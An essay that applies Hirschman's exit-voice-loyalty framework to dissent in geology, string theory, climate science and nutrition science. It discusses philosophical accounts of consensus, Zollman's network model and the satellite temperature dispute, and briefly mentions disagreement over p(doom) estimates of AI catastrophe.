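# Leaving, founding rivals or arguing inside: dissenters in four scientific fields and what they suggest for disagreement over AI catastrophe

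## Exit, voice and loyalty, and the four scientific fields

Exit and voice are two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, for example by buying from another shop, resigning from a party or emigrating. Voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or protesting. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and social scientists have since applied them to trade unions, public services, migration and many other subjects.

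Scientists who think that most of their colleagues are wrong face a similar choice. A dissenter, meaning a qualified researcher who rejects a claim that most specialists in the field accept, can keep arguing with those specialists, leave to work on something else, or do something in between. This choice affects how soon specialists notice a mistake and how well they can defend a correct view. Geologists argued over whether continents move, physicists over string theory, climate scientists over the human share in global warming, and nutrition scientists over saturated fat. Not all of these disputes have ended, and those that did ended very differently.

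A younger dispute concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster caused by AI, anywhere from under 1% to over 90%. Many people call this estimate p(doom). It is a personal judgement about something that has not happened, and it depends heavily on which disasters and years the person has in mind.

### Hirschman's argument

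Hirschman started from a puzzle he met in Nigeria in the 1960s. The state railway performed badly, although trucks competed with it even for bulky cargo such as peanuts, which travelled some 800 miles from the north to the ports. Competition seemed to make the railway worse, whereas economists generally expect it to push a lazy supplier to improve. The shippers who suffered most from bad service moved their goods to the trucks, and because the government covered the railway's losses, its managers barely felt the missing revenue. Hirschman thought that without the trucks, the people most likely to make trouble in the capital would have had to fight for a better railway, but they no longer needed it.

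The general argument begins with a decline in quality that managers could still repair if they learned of it in time. When customers exit, falling sales alert managers to the problem. In *Exit and Voice*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, Hirschman (2018) calls this signal powerful but somewhat blunt. Most people who leave have no interest in improving what they left, and managers learn that something is wrong without learning what. Voice supplies the missing information, but it is harder because complaining takes time, often achieves nothing unless others join in, and can bring reprisals from the people under criticism. Members who can do either will therefore often exit.

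The members who leave first may be the ones the organisation most needs. Suppose that teaching at a state school gets worse. The parents who care most about education notice early, and if they have the money they move their children to a private school. They could have told the head teacher what had gone wrong, and would have turned up at meetings until someone fixed it. Those who remain have noticed less, or mind less, or cannot pay. Hirschman contrasted this with a rise in price, which first drives away the customers who value the goods least. When quality falls, the customers who value it most may be the first to go, provided that something better is on sale for more money. He concluded that a complete monopoly can sometimes serve people better than weak competition, because its most demanding customers cannot leave.

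So easy exit weakens voice. Hirschman compared discontent to steam in a boiler, where whatever pressure escapes through departures is no longer available for protest. Some autocrats have let their critics emigrate, or ordered them to, for this reason. But Hirschman also held that the possibility of leaving can make a complaint more effective, because a manager who knows that an important customer could go elsewhere has a reason to listen to that customer's complaints.

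The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned these ideas into a small game, which helps to show how both effects can be true at once. A government takes from a citizen a benefit worth 1. Putting up with the loss is worth 0 to her, leaving is worth *E*, and complaining costs her *c*. Her continued membership is worth *L* to the government. To solve the game one works backwards from the moment when the government has ignored a complaint:

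- If *E* is below 0, the citizen stays anyway. The government then keeps both the benefit and the member, a total of 1 + *L*, whereas giving in would leave it with only *L*. It ignores her every time.
- If *E* is above 0, she leaves, and the government is left with 1. Giving in would leave it with *L*. It gives in only when *L* is greater than 1, which is to say when it needs her more than it needs what it took.
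- Even with a government that needs her, complaining brings the citizen 1 − *c*, and leaving at once brings her *E*. She bothers to complain only when 1 − *c* is greater than *E*.

Voice therefore works in the range 0 < *E* < 1 − *c*, and only for members whom the organisation needs. If complaining lowers a citizen's payoff by 0.2, a citizen whose exit is worth 0.5 will complain and get the benefit back. One whose exit is worth 0.9 will leave without complaining, and one whose exit is worth less than zero has no leverage. But a government that already knew these numbers would not take the benefit from a citizen who could win it back, so open protest occurs in the model only if someone is unsure about someone else's position.

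The game leaves out a possibility that mattered to Hirschman, that people with no way out sometimes organise. Luis Medina, another political scientist, gives the example of a dictator considering whether to multiply the price of water by five. Citizens can't stop drinking water or buy it more cheaply next door, so the increase may bring enough of them into the street at once to bring down the government. A model with one citizen and one government cannot represent this, because it assumes that people have already solved the problem of acting together. Hirschman argued that an organisation can work well when exit is very easy, if its managers watch sales closely, or when exit is almost impossible, if its members have built proper channels for complaint. Organisations do badly between these extremes, as the Nigerian railway did. Enough of its customers could leave to drain away the protest,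 but too little of the loss reached the managers to worry them.

Exit does not always reduce protest, either. The growing number of people leaving East Germany in 1989 led many who wanted to stay to demonstrate, and in 1993 Hirschman revised his claim that exit weakens voice to allow for this. His 1974 paper, reprinted as *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections* (1980), had already added new economic arguments in favour of voice.

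The third term in Hirschman's title is loyalty, an attachment that makes a dissatisfied member stay longer than the immediate benefits justify. He argued that it gives voice time to work by holding back members who would otherwise leave at the first sign of trouble. It also motivates them to try hard to save the organisation once its decline is serious, because they think of it as theirs. He made an exception for blind loyalty, which produces neither departures nor complaints. He also expected loyalty to be stronger where joining had demanded a lot, which fits academic life rather well. A researcher who has spent ten years learning a difficult technique is reluctant to conclude that it was the wrong one.

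### When the organisation is a research field

A research field has no membership list and, unlike a railway, no single manager. Journal editors, referees, grant panels, hiring committees and textbook writers all have some say in what counts as good work, and they answer to different employers. When a physicist gives up on string theory, nobody's sales fall. She can keep her post and salary and teach the same undergraduates while she works on something else, so the leading people in the field she left may not notice that she has gone, let alone ask why. They may therefore learn almost nothing from exit, which was already a blunt signal for the managers of Hirschman's firms.

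Departures can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Imagine 100 specialists, of whom 80 accept the dominant view and 20 reject it. If 15 of the 20 move to other topics, the share who accept the view rises from 80% to 94% (80 out of 85), though nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has arrived. An outsider who counts specialists or papers will see a growing consensus. How often this happens on such a scale is an empirical question, but the possibility is a reason to check who left a field before any reported consensus was measured.

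The game's inequality looks less encouraging when applied to scientists. A single critic's threat to leave has force only if the field needs that critic, and most fields can do without most people. Exceptions include someone who runs the only suitable instrument or whose reputation draws students and money. For everyone else *L* is small, so voice has to work by persuading colleagues rather than threatening them. Scientists say their disputes should be settled that way anyway, but it means a dissenter whose arguments fail has little to bargain with.

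Leaving is also much less risky for some scientists than for others. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2015) applies Hirschman's scheme to scholars who are unhappy with the established system of academic publishing. Many of those who have moved to new kinds of outlet have tenure, which protects them from dismissal. Others face what the paper calls "enforced loyalty", because the metrics that decide their careers are tied to the traditional journals. The paper covers where scholars publish, not what they believe about nature, so it is only indirect evidence on scientific dissent, but the same difference plausibly holds there too. A tenured professor can drop the dominant theory and lose some invitations, whereas a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract needs letters, citations and a next job from people who hold that theory, so both exit and voice are too risky for her.

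On the other hand, science has far more built-in room for complaint than a railway does. Finding fault with other people's claims is part of the job, and seminars, referee reports and published comments exist for that purpose. In the dictionary entry, Hirschman borrows a distinction from the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell between horizontal voice, which is criticism that members exchange among themselves, and vertical voice, which they address to whoever is in charge. Horizontal voice is plentiful in science departments. Vertical voice has no obvious recipient when nobody is in charge, and its nearest equivalents are the grant application, the job talk and the submission to a leading journal. A doubt can therefore be widely known within a field for years without affecting any decision about funding or jobs.

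The largest difference is that scientific dissenters and the majority disagree about whether the field has gone wrong at all, while Hirschman's parents can mostly agree that the school has got worse, even if they may disagree about what to do. Because the scientific majority may well be right, we can't judge voice by whether the dissenters win. A fairer measure is whether their dissent leads the field to correct an error, run a test or state its uncertainty better, which can happen even when they are mistaken.

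### Four routes, and silence

Dissenting scientists have four main routes. The most straightforward is to argue inside the field, presenting papers, data and conference talks to their opponents. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, did this when he proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the earth's mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and that these currents drag the continents along. According to Oreskes in *Continental Drift*, his papers had many readers, and many geologists thought he had found the cause of the movement. But opposition continued, particularly in the United States.

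A second option is to found a rival programme, a separately funded or housed line of research built on the dissenting view. In Hirschman's terms this combines exit and voice, because its members leave the dominant group's laboratories and grants but keep working on the same question and publishing where their opponents can see it. A rival programme also makes exit more practical. Hirschman observes that people can withdraw from a relationship that meets a vital need only if they can set up the same relationship with someone else. Scientists need colleagues, students and money, and a rival programme supplies these to dissenters who would otherwise have to accept the dominant view or abandon their research.

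Leaving, or exit, here means quitting a field, post or community because one disagrees with its direction. A physicist who moves into biology because she has come to like it better has not exited in this sense, though her list of publications can look identical to that of someone who left in disagreement. Dissenters can also make an outside appeal, taking the dispute to the public, the courts or the government instead of to colleagues. This is still voice, but the audience can often grant what colleagues refuse and can seldom check the technical claims for itself.

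The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that Hirschman had treated whether to leave and whether to speak as one decision. Separating them gives four combinations: people can resign with an open letter, resign quietly, stay and argue, or stay and say nothing. Barry also thought that loyalty, as Hirschman used it, was an equation-filler that could account for almost any outcome. That complaint is a little harsh, but there is a real danger of calling every quiet member loyal, when some are afraid, some are busy and some have concluded that nobody is listening. Silent dissenters are also the hardest to study, because they publish nothing on the point at issue. Anyone who measures opinion by reading the literature will take them for supporters of the majority or miss them altogether.

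People can take more than one of these routes, and they move between them as circumstances change. A scientist may argue inside for a decade, leave, and only then write a popular book.

### What each field agreed on

All four fields have been consensus-heavy for at least part of their history, meaning that one view dominated posts, funding and teaching. A field can be consensus-heavy whether or not the evidence has settled the matter.

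**Geology.** Until the 1960s most earth scientists held that continents do not move sideways. The belief came from nineteenth-century theories in which the earth shrinks as it cools. In James Dwight Dana's North American version, continents and oceans were permanent. In Eduard Suess's European version, blocks of crust sank to become sea floor and old sea floor became land, but neither moved sideways. Oreskes, a historian of science, lists three discoveries that had discredited the shrinking-earth theory by the early twentieth century. Mapping in the Alps and the Appalachians implied far more crumpling than cooling could produce, gravity measurements indicated that mountains float on denser material, and radioactivity turned out to be a source of new heat. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, then proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most earth scientists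 still believed that continents were fixed, even though the theory behind that belief had failed. *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes 1999) recounts that resistance was fiercest in the United States, where earth scientists united against drift and even called it unscientific. European geologists were more receptive. A decisive test became possible only after the Second World War. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, and the earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, then the sea bed should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, proposed this independently, and by 1966 magnetic surveys had confirmed it. By the early 1970s plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, had become the common framework of the earth sciences.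 Geologists can now measure the motion by satellite, at a few centimetres a year.

**String theory.** Physicists have one very successful theory of gravity, general relativity, and another of matter at small scales, quantum mechanics, but they do not know how to combine them. A theory that did so would be a theory of quantum gravity. String theorists replace point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings, and one possible vibration has the properties of the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed this use of strings in 1974. Few physicists took much notice until 1984, when Michael Green and Schwarz showed that certain mathematical inconsistencies, which many had expected to be fatal, cancel out. Within some years string theory was the leading route to quantum gravity in most of the influential departments, and by headcount it probably still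 is. This agreement is unusual because it is about where to look, and plenty of string theorists would decline to say that the theory is true of our universe. Testing it directly would require energies around a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Many physicists hoped that the collider would find supersymmetric particles, heavier partners of the known ones, which string theory makes natural. It has not found them, but string theory does not fix how heavy they should be, so their absence is little evidence against the theory. As of 2026 no experiment has confirmed or excluded string theory. Its mathematics has proved useful in studying black holes and some exotic materials, which supporters count in its favour but critics consider irrelevant. Smaller groups pursue alternatives such as loop quantum gravity, in which space itself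 comes in discrete pieces.

**Climate science.** Chemists and physicists have known since the 1850s that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal could warm the planet. Whether human emissions were already doing so remained an open question for much longer. The turning point came in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that the balance of evidence pointed to a discernible human influence. Its wording grew firmer with each report. In 2021 it called the human influence on warming unequivocal, with a best estimate that people had caused about 1.1°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, which is essentially all the warming over that period. Reviews of the published literature find that well over 90% of the papers that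 take a position agree. The claim has also passed tests it could have failed. A brighter sun should warm the whole atmosphere, while extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower part and cool the stratosphere above it, and weather balloons and satellites have recorded the second pattern. As of 2026, whether humans are causing the warming is about as settled as a question of this kind gets, and climate scientists now argue mostly about how much and how fast the planet will warm. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a spread that matters a great deal for planning sea defences.

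**Nutrition science.** The claim that saturated fat, the kind in butter and fatty meat, is a main cause of heart disease has two links. Saturated fat raises cholesterol in the blood, and high cholesterol clogs the arteries. Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed an early version in 1953, linking fatty diets in general to deaths from heart disease. His later Seven Countries Study followed 12,763 middle-aged men and found more coronary disease in regions where people ate more saturated fat. Critics objected from the start that a correlation between countries or regions does not establish a cause. In a 1957 report for the American Heart Association, five physicians wrote only that diet "may play an important role". Many American households were cooking from "heart healthy" recipe books in the 1960s, but the federal heart institute did not endorse the hypothesis until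 the 1980s, when specialists still disagreed about it. The proper test is a trial that assigns people at random to different diets and counts heart attacks, but it needs thousands of volunteers who keep to the diet for years, and good trials are scarce. Drug trials and genetic studies have since made it very hard to doubt that LDL cholesterol, the form that builds up in artery walls, causes heart disease. The evidence that eating less saturated fat prevents much of it is weaker. A 2020 review of randomised trials by Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, found about 17% fewer cardiovascular events among people who cut down, with little or no effect on deaths. The benefit seems to depend on what people eat instead, and replacing butter with vegetable oil helps more than replacing it with white bread. The practical advice remains unsettled. American dietary guidelines published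 in January 2026 kept the ceiling of 10% of calories from saturated fat while also recommending full-fat dairy products.

### How far the evidence supports each consensus

The four consensuses differ in how well the evidence supports them. The geologists who insisted on fixed continents were wrong. Climate scientists are right about the human cause of recent warming, as far as anyone can be right about a system of that size, and several independent lines of evidence support them. Nutrition scientists have strong evidence about cholesterol and weaker evidence about how much harm saturated fat does by itself. Experiments have not been able to show whether string theorists are right, and their agreement amounts to a bet on where the answer is most likely to lie.

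The same behaviour should therefore be judged differently in each field. A grant panel that turned down a continental-drift project in 1935 was probably holding the science back, while one that today turns down a proposal to show that the sun explains recent warming is probably saving money. A panel that rejects an alternative to string theory is harder to judge, because nobody knows what the field is giving up. Dissenters in all four fields can say they were shut out, and they may all be right, but that does not show who had the better argument.

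The fields also differ in how soon a decisive test could arrive, partly through luck. The magnetic surveys that settled the question of continental drift existed largely because the United States Office of Naval Research had been paying for studies of the sea floor since the Second World War, for military reasons rather than to test Wegener's theory. Oreskes notes that large volumes of data had already accumulated by the time Vine, Matthews and Morley worked out what to look for in them. There is no comparable military reason to build an accelerator a million billion times more powerful than the present one.

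## What makes dissent productive

Dissent is productive when it makes a field correct an error, run a test or state its uncertainty better. Whether it does so depends on how other specialists respond, so being right is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Albert Einstein's objection to quantum mechanics was wrong but very productive. Quantum mechanics predicts that two particles that have interacted stay linked, so measuring one tells you about the other, however far apart they are. In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues argued that the theory must therefore leave something out, and Einstein thought each particle had carried its properties with it all along. In 1964 the physicist John Bell took up this argument and proved that if particles behave as Einstein supposed, the results of certain paired measurements can agree only up to a definite limit. Since the 1970s experimenters have repeatedly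 found agreement beyond that limit, which shows that particles don't behave as Einstein supposed. Without his objection, physicists would probably have taken much longer to learn this.

Some doctors who suspected that bacteria cause stomach ulcers were right but unproductive. In the mid-twentieth century, most specialists blamed acid. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes a study by Freedberg and Barron, who had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that only a silver stain would show them reliably. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who had cited their paper, examined samples from 1,180 people with a different stain, found no bacteria, and concluded that there were none to find. The Greek physician John Lykoudis treated ulcers with antibiotics and was fined for it, according to *Communication and Diversity*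 (2014), a set of lecture slides on models of science. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium responsible in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

Popularity is a poor guide to whether dissent is productive. A critic can draw large audiences without giving specialists anything to check, while a referee unknown outside the field can make an author redo an analysis. Tolerating dissent isn't enough either, since a department can give a sceptic an office and a regular seminar slot without changing how it works.

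The definition is hard to apply because we have to guess whether the field would have run the test anyway. Almost any objection will also prompt a test somewhere if a critic repeats it often enough, so a test should count only if specialists did not already know how it would come out. But a good critic can help even when every test supports the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that only open criticism can assure us that our true beliefs are justified. Specialists who have had to answer a capable opponent can usually explain why they believe what they do and how sure they are.

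### Longino's conditions for criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino asked what a scientific community needs if criticism is to do this work. Scientists interpret data with the help of background assumptions, and some of those assumptions are biased. People seldom notice an assumption that all their colleagues share, so they need critics who don't share it. Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a survey of the philosophical debate, lists the four conditions from Longino's book *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

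- Critics have public places in which to criticise, such as journals and conferences.
- The community responds to criticism, which Longino calls uptake.
- Members publicly recognise common standards for judging theories.
- Members have tempered equality of intellectual authority. Only ability and relevant expertise decide who may take part, so rank and connections should not count, but a complete novice has no claim to an equal hearing.

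Longino treats an agreement as collective knowledge if and only if the community that reached it meets all four conditions. The warning about the stain shows how a community can meet most of them and still fail. Freedberg and Barron had a place to publish, and they appealed to laboratory standards that Palmer would have accepted. But they lacked uptake, since citing their warning and then using the wrong stain is not much of a response.

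Alvin Goldman pointed out that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals could meet the conditions on a lenient reading, while evolutionary biologists fail them on a strict reading because they do not engage with creationists. Miriam Solomon and Alan Richardson added that scientists have acquired plenty of knowledge without following these norms, and that a community can have excellent arrangements for criticism but no critics. These objections are serious if the conditions are meant to define knowledge, but less so if the list is used only to find where a particular criticism stalled. However, Goldman's example still raises the awkward question of how long specialists must keep answering people they have already answered.

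### Solomon and Miller on what agreement is worth

Longino hoped for rational agreement, though she accepted that some reasonable disagreements may never end. Solomon thinks agreement is the wrong goal. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she argued from the history of science that consensus often comes about by accident, when separate interests and influences happen to push people the same way and rival theories get less attention than they deserve. She called these influences decision vectors. Some are empirical, such as a theory's success in prediction or technology, and others are not, such as pride, ideology or a liking for simple theories.

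Solomon's remedy is to look at how researchers are spread across theories. Each theory should attract researchers in proportion to its successes. They should all work on the same theory only when it has all the empirical successes, which she considers rare. On this view, a field with lasting dissent may be healthy. She later criticised the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health on similar grounds. She argued that a consensus statement is premature while the evidence is insufficient and redundant once it is clear, and that the organisers usually missed the short period in between. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel replied that such conferences can answer policy questions that never come up in ordinary research.

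Solomon's rule works best where rival theories each have some successes to count. It gives little guidance on quantum gravity, where no programme has a distinctive experimental success, so researchers cannot be distributed in proportion to success. Alison Wylie objected that the social obstacles that spoil discussion also distort how researchers are distributed, and Solomon does not explain how to remove them.

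People outside a field usually want to know something else, namely whether they should believe what the specialists agree on. Miller treats this as a search for the best explanation of the agreement. Specialists may agree because they know something, but they may also agree because it suits some practical purpose, because they were lucky, or because someone has misled them. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold:

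- The specialists mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions, so that the agreement is real.
- The evidence appears to come from several different techniques and methods that point the same way.
- The people who agree are socially diverse. They include, for instance, men and women, conservatives and liberals, and researchers from companies and from public institutions.

Miller defends the social condition with an imaginary case. Suppose that population studies, animal experiments and work on cells all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that tobacco companies paid for every one of them. The evidence looks varied, but a sensible reader would want to hear from someone with a different funder. Jacob Stegenga disagrees that diversity is necessary in principle. He thinks rigorous methods of assessing evidence can constrain how people interpret it,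 and that too much diversity makes this harder. He may be right, but an outsider can find out who paid for a study far more easily than she can check its methods. Exit has a further drawback under Miller's condition. If the people who leave a field mostly share one outlook, agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence than before, even if every paper they publish is sound.

### Zollman's model

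Solomon worked from historical cases. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used a computer simulation, and concluded that a community of scientists can sometimes be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. He borrowed the model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, set out how it works:

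1. An old method, A, succeeds half the time, and everybody knows this. A new method, B, succeeds with probability 0.5 + *ε*, where *ε* is a small number. The scientists know only that B's rate is either 0.5 + *ε* or 0.5 − *ε*.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better method. She uses B if her belief is above 0.5 and A if it is below.
3. In each round she tries her chosen method *n* times. She then revises her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to.
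4. The rounds continue until everyone uses A or everyone is almost certain that B is better.

Scientists learn about method B only by trying it. If B is better but an unlucky run persuades everyone to go back to method A, they gather no more evidence about B and the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman compared two ways of sharing results in groups of three to ten scientists. In some groups everyone saw all the results, while in others the scientists were arranged in a ring and each saw only the results of two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but more often agreed on the wrong method.

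A smaller example with invented numbers shows why. Three research groups begin undecided whether B works 60% or 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%. Each success multiplies the odds that the rate is 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A group will therefore prefer A exactly when fewer than half of the trials of B it knows about have succeeded. Suppose it then drops B.

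If three groups each run 10 trials and pool the results, they all see the same 30 trials and reach the same verdict. The chance that fewer than 15 of the 30 succeed is about 9.7%. If the groups work in isolation, each has a 16.6% chance of seeing fewer than 5 successes in 10. The chance that all three do is 0.166 × 0.166 × 0.166, or about 0.5%. The table also gives these chances for 100 trials per group.

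| Illustration | All three groups drop B | At least one group drops B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trials each, pooled | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 10 trials each, isolated | 0.5% | 42% |
| 100 trials each, pooled | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 100 trials each, isolated | under 0.001% | 5% |

Each isolated group is more likely to be wrong than the pooled groups are, and there is a 42% chance that at least one of them abandons the better method, B. The advantage of isolation is that at least one group will almost certainly still be using B and can later show the others that it works. But the groups have to talk to each other eventually, or those that abandoned B through bad luck will never find out that it was better.

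A field therefore needs variety that lasts for a while and then ends, which Zollman called transient diversity. In later work he found that stubborn scientists can also supply it, because they keep testing an unpromising method after others have given up. Stubbornness or isolation alone can help, but simulated scientists who are both stubborn and isolated may never agree.

The lower half of the table suggests that the benefit can easily disappear. With 100 trials per group, pooling almost never misleads anyone, and isolation mainly leaves more groups in error. Rosenstock and colleagues found much the same when they ran the full simulation with a wider range of numbers. Zollman had set B's success rate at 0.501, barely above A's 0.5. With ten scientists making 1,000 tries per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B's rate was 0.51 and vanished by 0.525. The advantage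 also shrank as groups grew. With 100 scientists and B's rate back at 0.501, fully connected groups found the better method 99.12% of the time and rings 100% of the time, but the connected groups needed an average of 20 rounds and the rings 1,977.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when there are few scientists, their batches of data are small and the two methods are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that good data are scarcest in these conditions, so hiding some of the data seems perverse. They would rather require more evidence before anyone settles the question, or have some researchers keep exploring the less promising option while everyone still sees all the results.

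The main historical example has not held up well either. Zollman suggested that the bacterial theory of ulcers might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer published, and only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Specialists had already abandoned the theory, so his study can hardly be the reason they did. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that historians will easily find another case in which the rapid spread of a misleading result, rather than dogmatism or bias, made a whole field give up a better theory.

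Laboratory experiments offer some support, though they do not all agree. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which teams of six solved problems by building on earlier inventions. Teams whose members could all see every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, but less connected teams were much more likely to do so. By contrast, an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that poorly connected groups generally did worse.

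Wu and O'Connor conclude that research funders are better placed to preserve variety than anyone who tries to restrict communication. A funder can put most of its money into the leading approach and some into others, while researchers can still read each other's papers. They make an exception for short periods of isolation that serve as a check. The astronomers who imaged a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope split into four teams, which worked separately and with different methods before comparing their images. The images were similar, and the astronomers could trust them more because no team could have copied another's mistake.

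### When dissent does harm

Simulated scientists can be unlucky or stubborn, but they report their results honestly and try to find the better method. Real dissent is sometimes less innocent. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue that some of it obstructs the growth of knowledge. Scientists can lose a great deal of time answering unhelpful objections, and can become afraid to work on certain topics or to state their conclusions as firmly as they think the evidence allows.

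Their main example is the dispute over the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes that shows northern temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century after many centuries of little change. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, first blamed the graph's shape on bad data and then on a statistical convention. Biddle and Leuschner consider both claims badly flawed, and climate scientists soon rejected them. But in 2005 the congressman Joe Barton cited a newspaper article about the dispute in letters to Mann and others. He demanded Mann's computer code, an account of his research history and lists of his funding sources. Mann later wrote that replying had taken much of his time and forced him to hire lawyers.

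Biddle and Leuschner don't think motives explain what is wrong with such dissent. They agree that something was wrong when the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to regulation, offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted an IPCC report. But scientists routinely set out to obtain a particular result, and the desire for money or fame can usefully draw some of them to neglected approaches. Some climate sceptics are also sincere, and it is very hard to establish anybody's motives.

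Biddle and Leuschner turn instead to inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Miller summarises their four conditions, which together are enough to make dissent from a hypothesis harmful:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as the cost of needless regulation, and would rather expose the public to risk.
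- The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Much unpopular science passes the test. Alfred Wegener would have passed even if his evidence for moving continents had been as poor as his American critics believed, because no one would have been hurt if geologists had wrongly accepted that continents move.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann worry more about efforts to curb harmful dissent than about the dissent itself. They gave their reasons in papers published in 2013 and 2014, before Biddle and Leuschner's article appeared. They argued that if politicians and the public expect scientists to agree publicly before anyone acts, legitimate dissenters will be pressed to keep quiet and science will be held to a standard it can seldom meet. They also asked who is entitled to decide that a critic is not engaging in good faith, and when a community may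 stop replying. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they argued that nobody has a reliable test for separating harmful dissent from useful dissent.

The condition about established standards is most exposed to this worry, since dissenters often claim that the field's standards are the problem. Miller would let specialists set a dissent aside when something like a financial interest best explains it, but this brings back the problem of proving motives. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* takes a third position, that dissent does harm when someone produces skewed research and spreads it effectively among the public, and that neither hidden agendas nor severe consequences are necessary or sufficient for that harm. This test would at least direct attention to the quality of the research and how people use it, which are easier to examine than a critic's motives.

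Even then, the same criticism can do harm and some good. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the hockey stick and similar reconstructions. It advised against the statistical convention that McIntyre and McKitrick had criticised, found that the convention made little difference to the overall shape, and expressed much less confidence in estimates for the centuries before 1600 than in later ones. This counts in the critics' favour under the definition of productive dissent, because climate scientists gained a better method and a clearer statement of uncertainty. However, members of Congress had asked for the review because of the political row, so it is hard to know whether climate scientists could have gained these benefits without the lawyers' involvement.

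## Arguing inside the field

Few dissenting scientists end up in legal disputes. Most argue in papers and at conferences, and their opponents reply in writing. The effect of these exchanges depends partly on whether dissenters can keep their jobs while they argue, and partly on whether their opponents can check their claims. Checking was easiest in the dispute over satellite temperatures, because both sides used the same measurements.

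### The satellite temperature record

In 1990 John Christy, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, and Roy Spencer, then at NASA, published a temperature record for the lowest several kilometres of the atmosphere. They calculated it from the microwaves that oxygen gives off, which are stronger when it is warmer. American weather satellites had been measuring these microwaves since late 1978. Thermometers on the ground showed the world warming, but the satellite record showed almost no trend. In climate models the lower atmosphere warms at least as fast as the surface, so something was wrong with the thermometers, the models or the satellite record.

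RealClimate's *John Christy*, a set of posts on a blog run by climate scientists, is hostile to the two men but gives the numbers. In the early 1990s their record showed cooling of 0.04°C per decade between 1979 and 1993. In 1994 Christy and Richard McNider removed the effects of El Niño and volcanic eruptions and found underlying warming of 0.09°C per decade. They said models predicted four times as much, 0.3 to 0.4°C per decade. James Hansen and colleagues objected in 1995 that neither of the modelling papers Christy and McNider cited was meant to simulate those years. They thought a fair prediction for the period was 0.1 to 0.15°C per decade.

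The larger mistake was in the satellite record. Friction with the thin upper air makes satellites sink slowly. Christy and Spencer isolated the temperature of the lower atmosphere by comparing views at different angles, and those angles change as a satellite sinks, which created a false cooling trend. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of Remote Sensing Systems, a small Californian company, calculated that this error was about 0.12°C per decade, three times the size of the cooling in the early record. Christy and Spencer accepted the point, though other corrections they made at the same time partly offset its effect.

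The time of day at which a satellite passes over a place also drifts. A satellite that used to cross at two in the afternoon may later cross at five, when the air temperature is different, so analysts have to adjust for the change. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that Christy and Spencer had made part of this adjustment in the wrong direction. Christy and Spencer thanked them in *Science* the same year and raised their trend from 0.088 to 0.123°C per decade. This correction of 0.035°C per decade was less than a third the size of the one for sinking orbits. In 2006 a US government assessment that Christy helped write concluded that the satellite record no longer conflicted with surface warming globally, although a discrepancy remained in the tropics.

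Christy had a university post, and other scientists needed him. He and Spencer had built the first record of its kind, NASA had given them a medal for it, and the IPCC made Christy a lead author of its 2001 report. But the raw measurements came from public satellites, so Wentz's team could process them independently. If Christy and Spencer had owned the instruments, their colleagues would have needed them even more and found it much harder to catch their mistakes.

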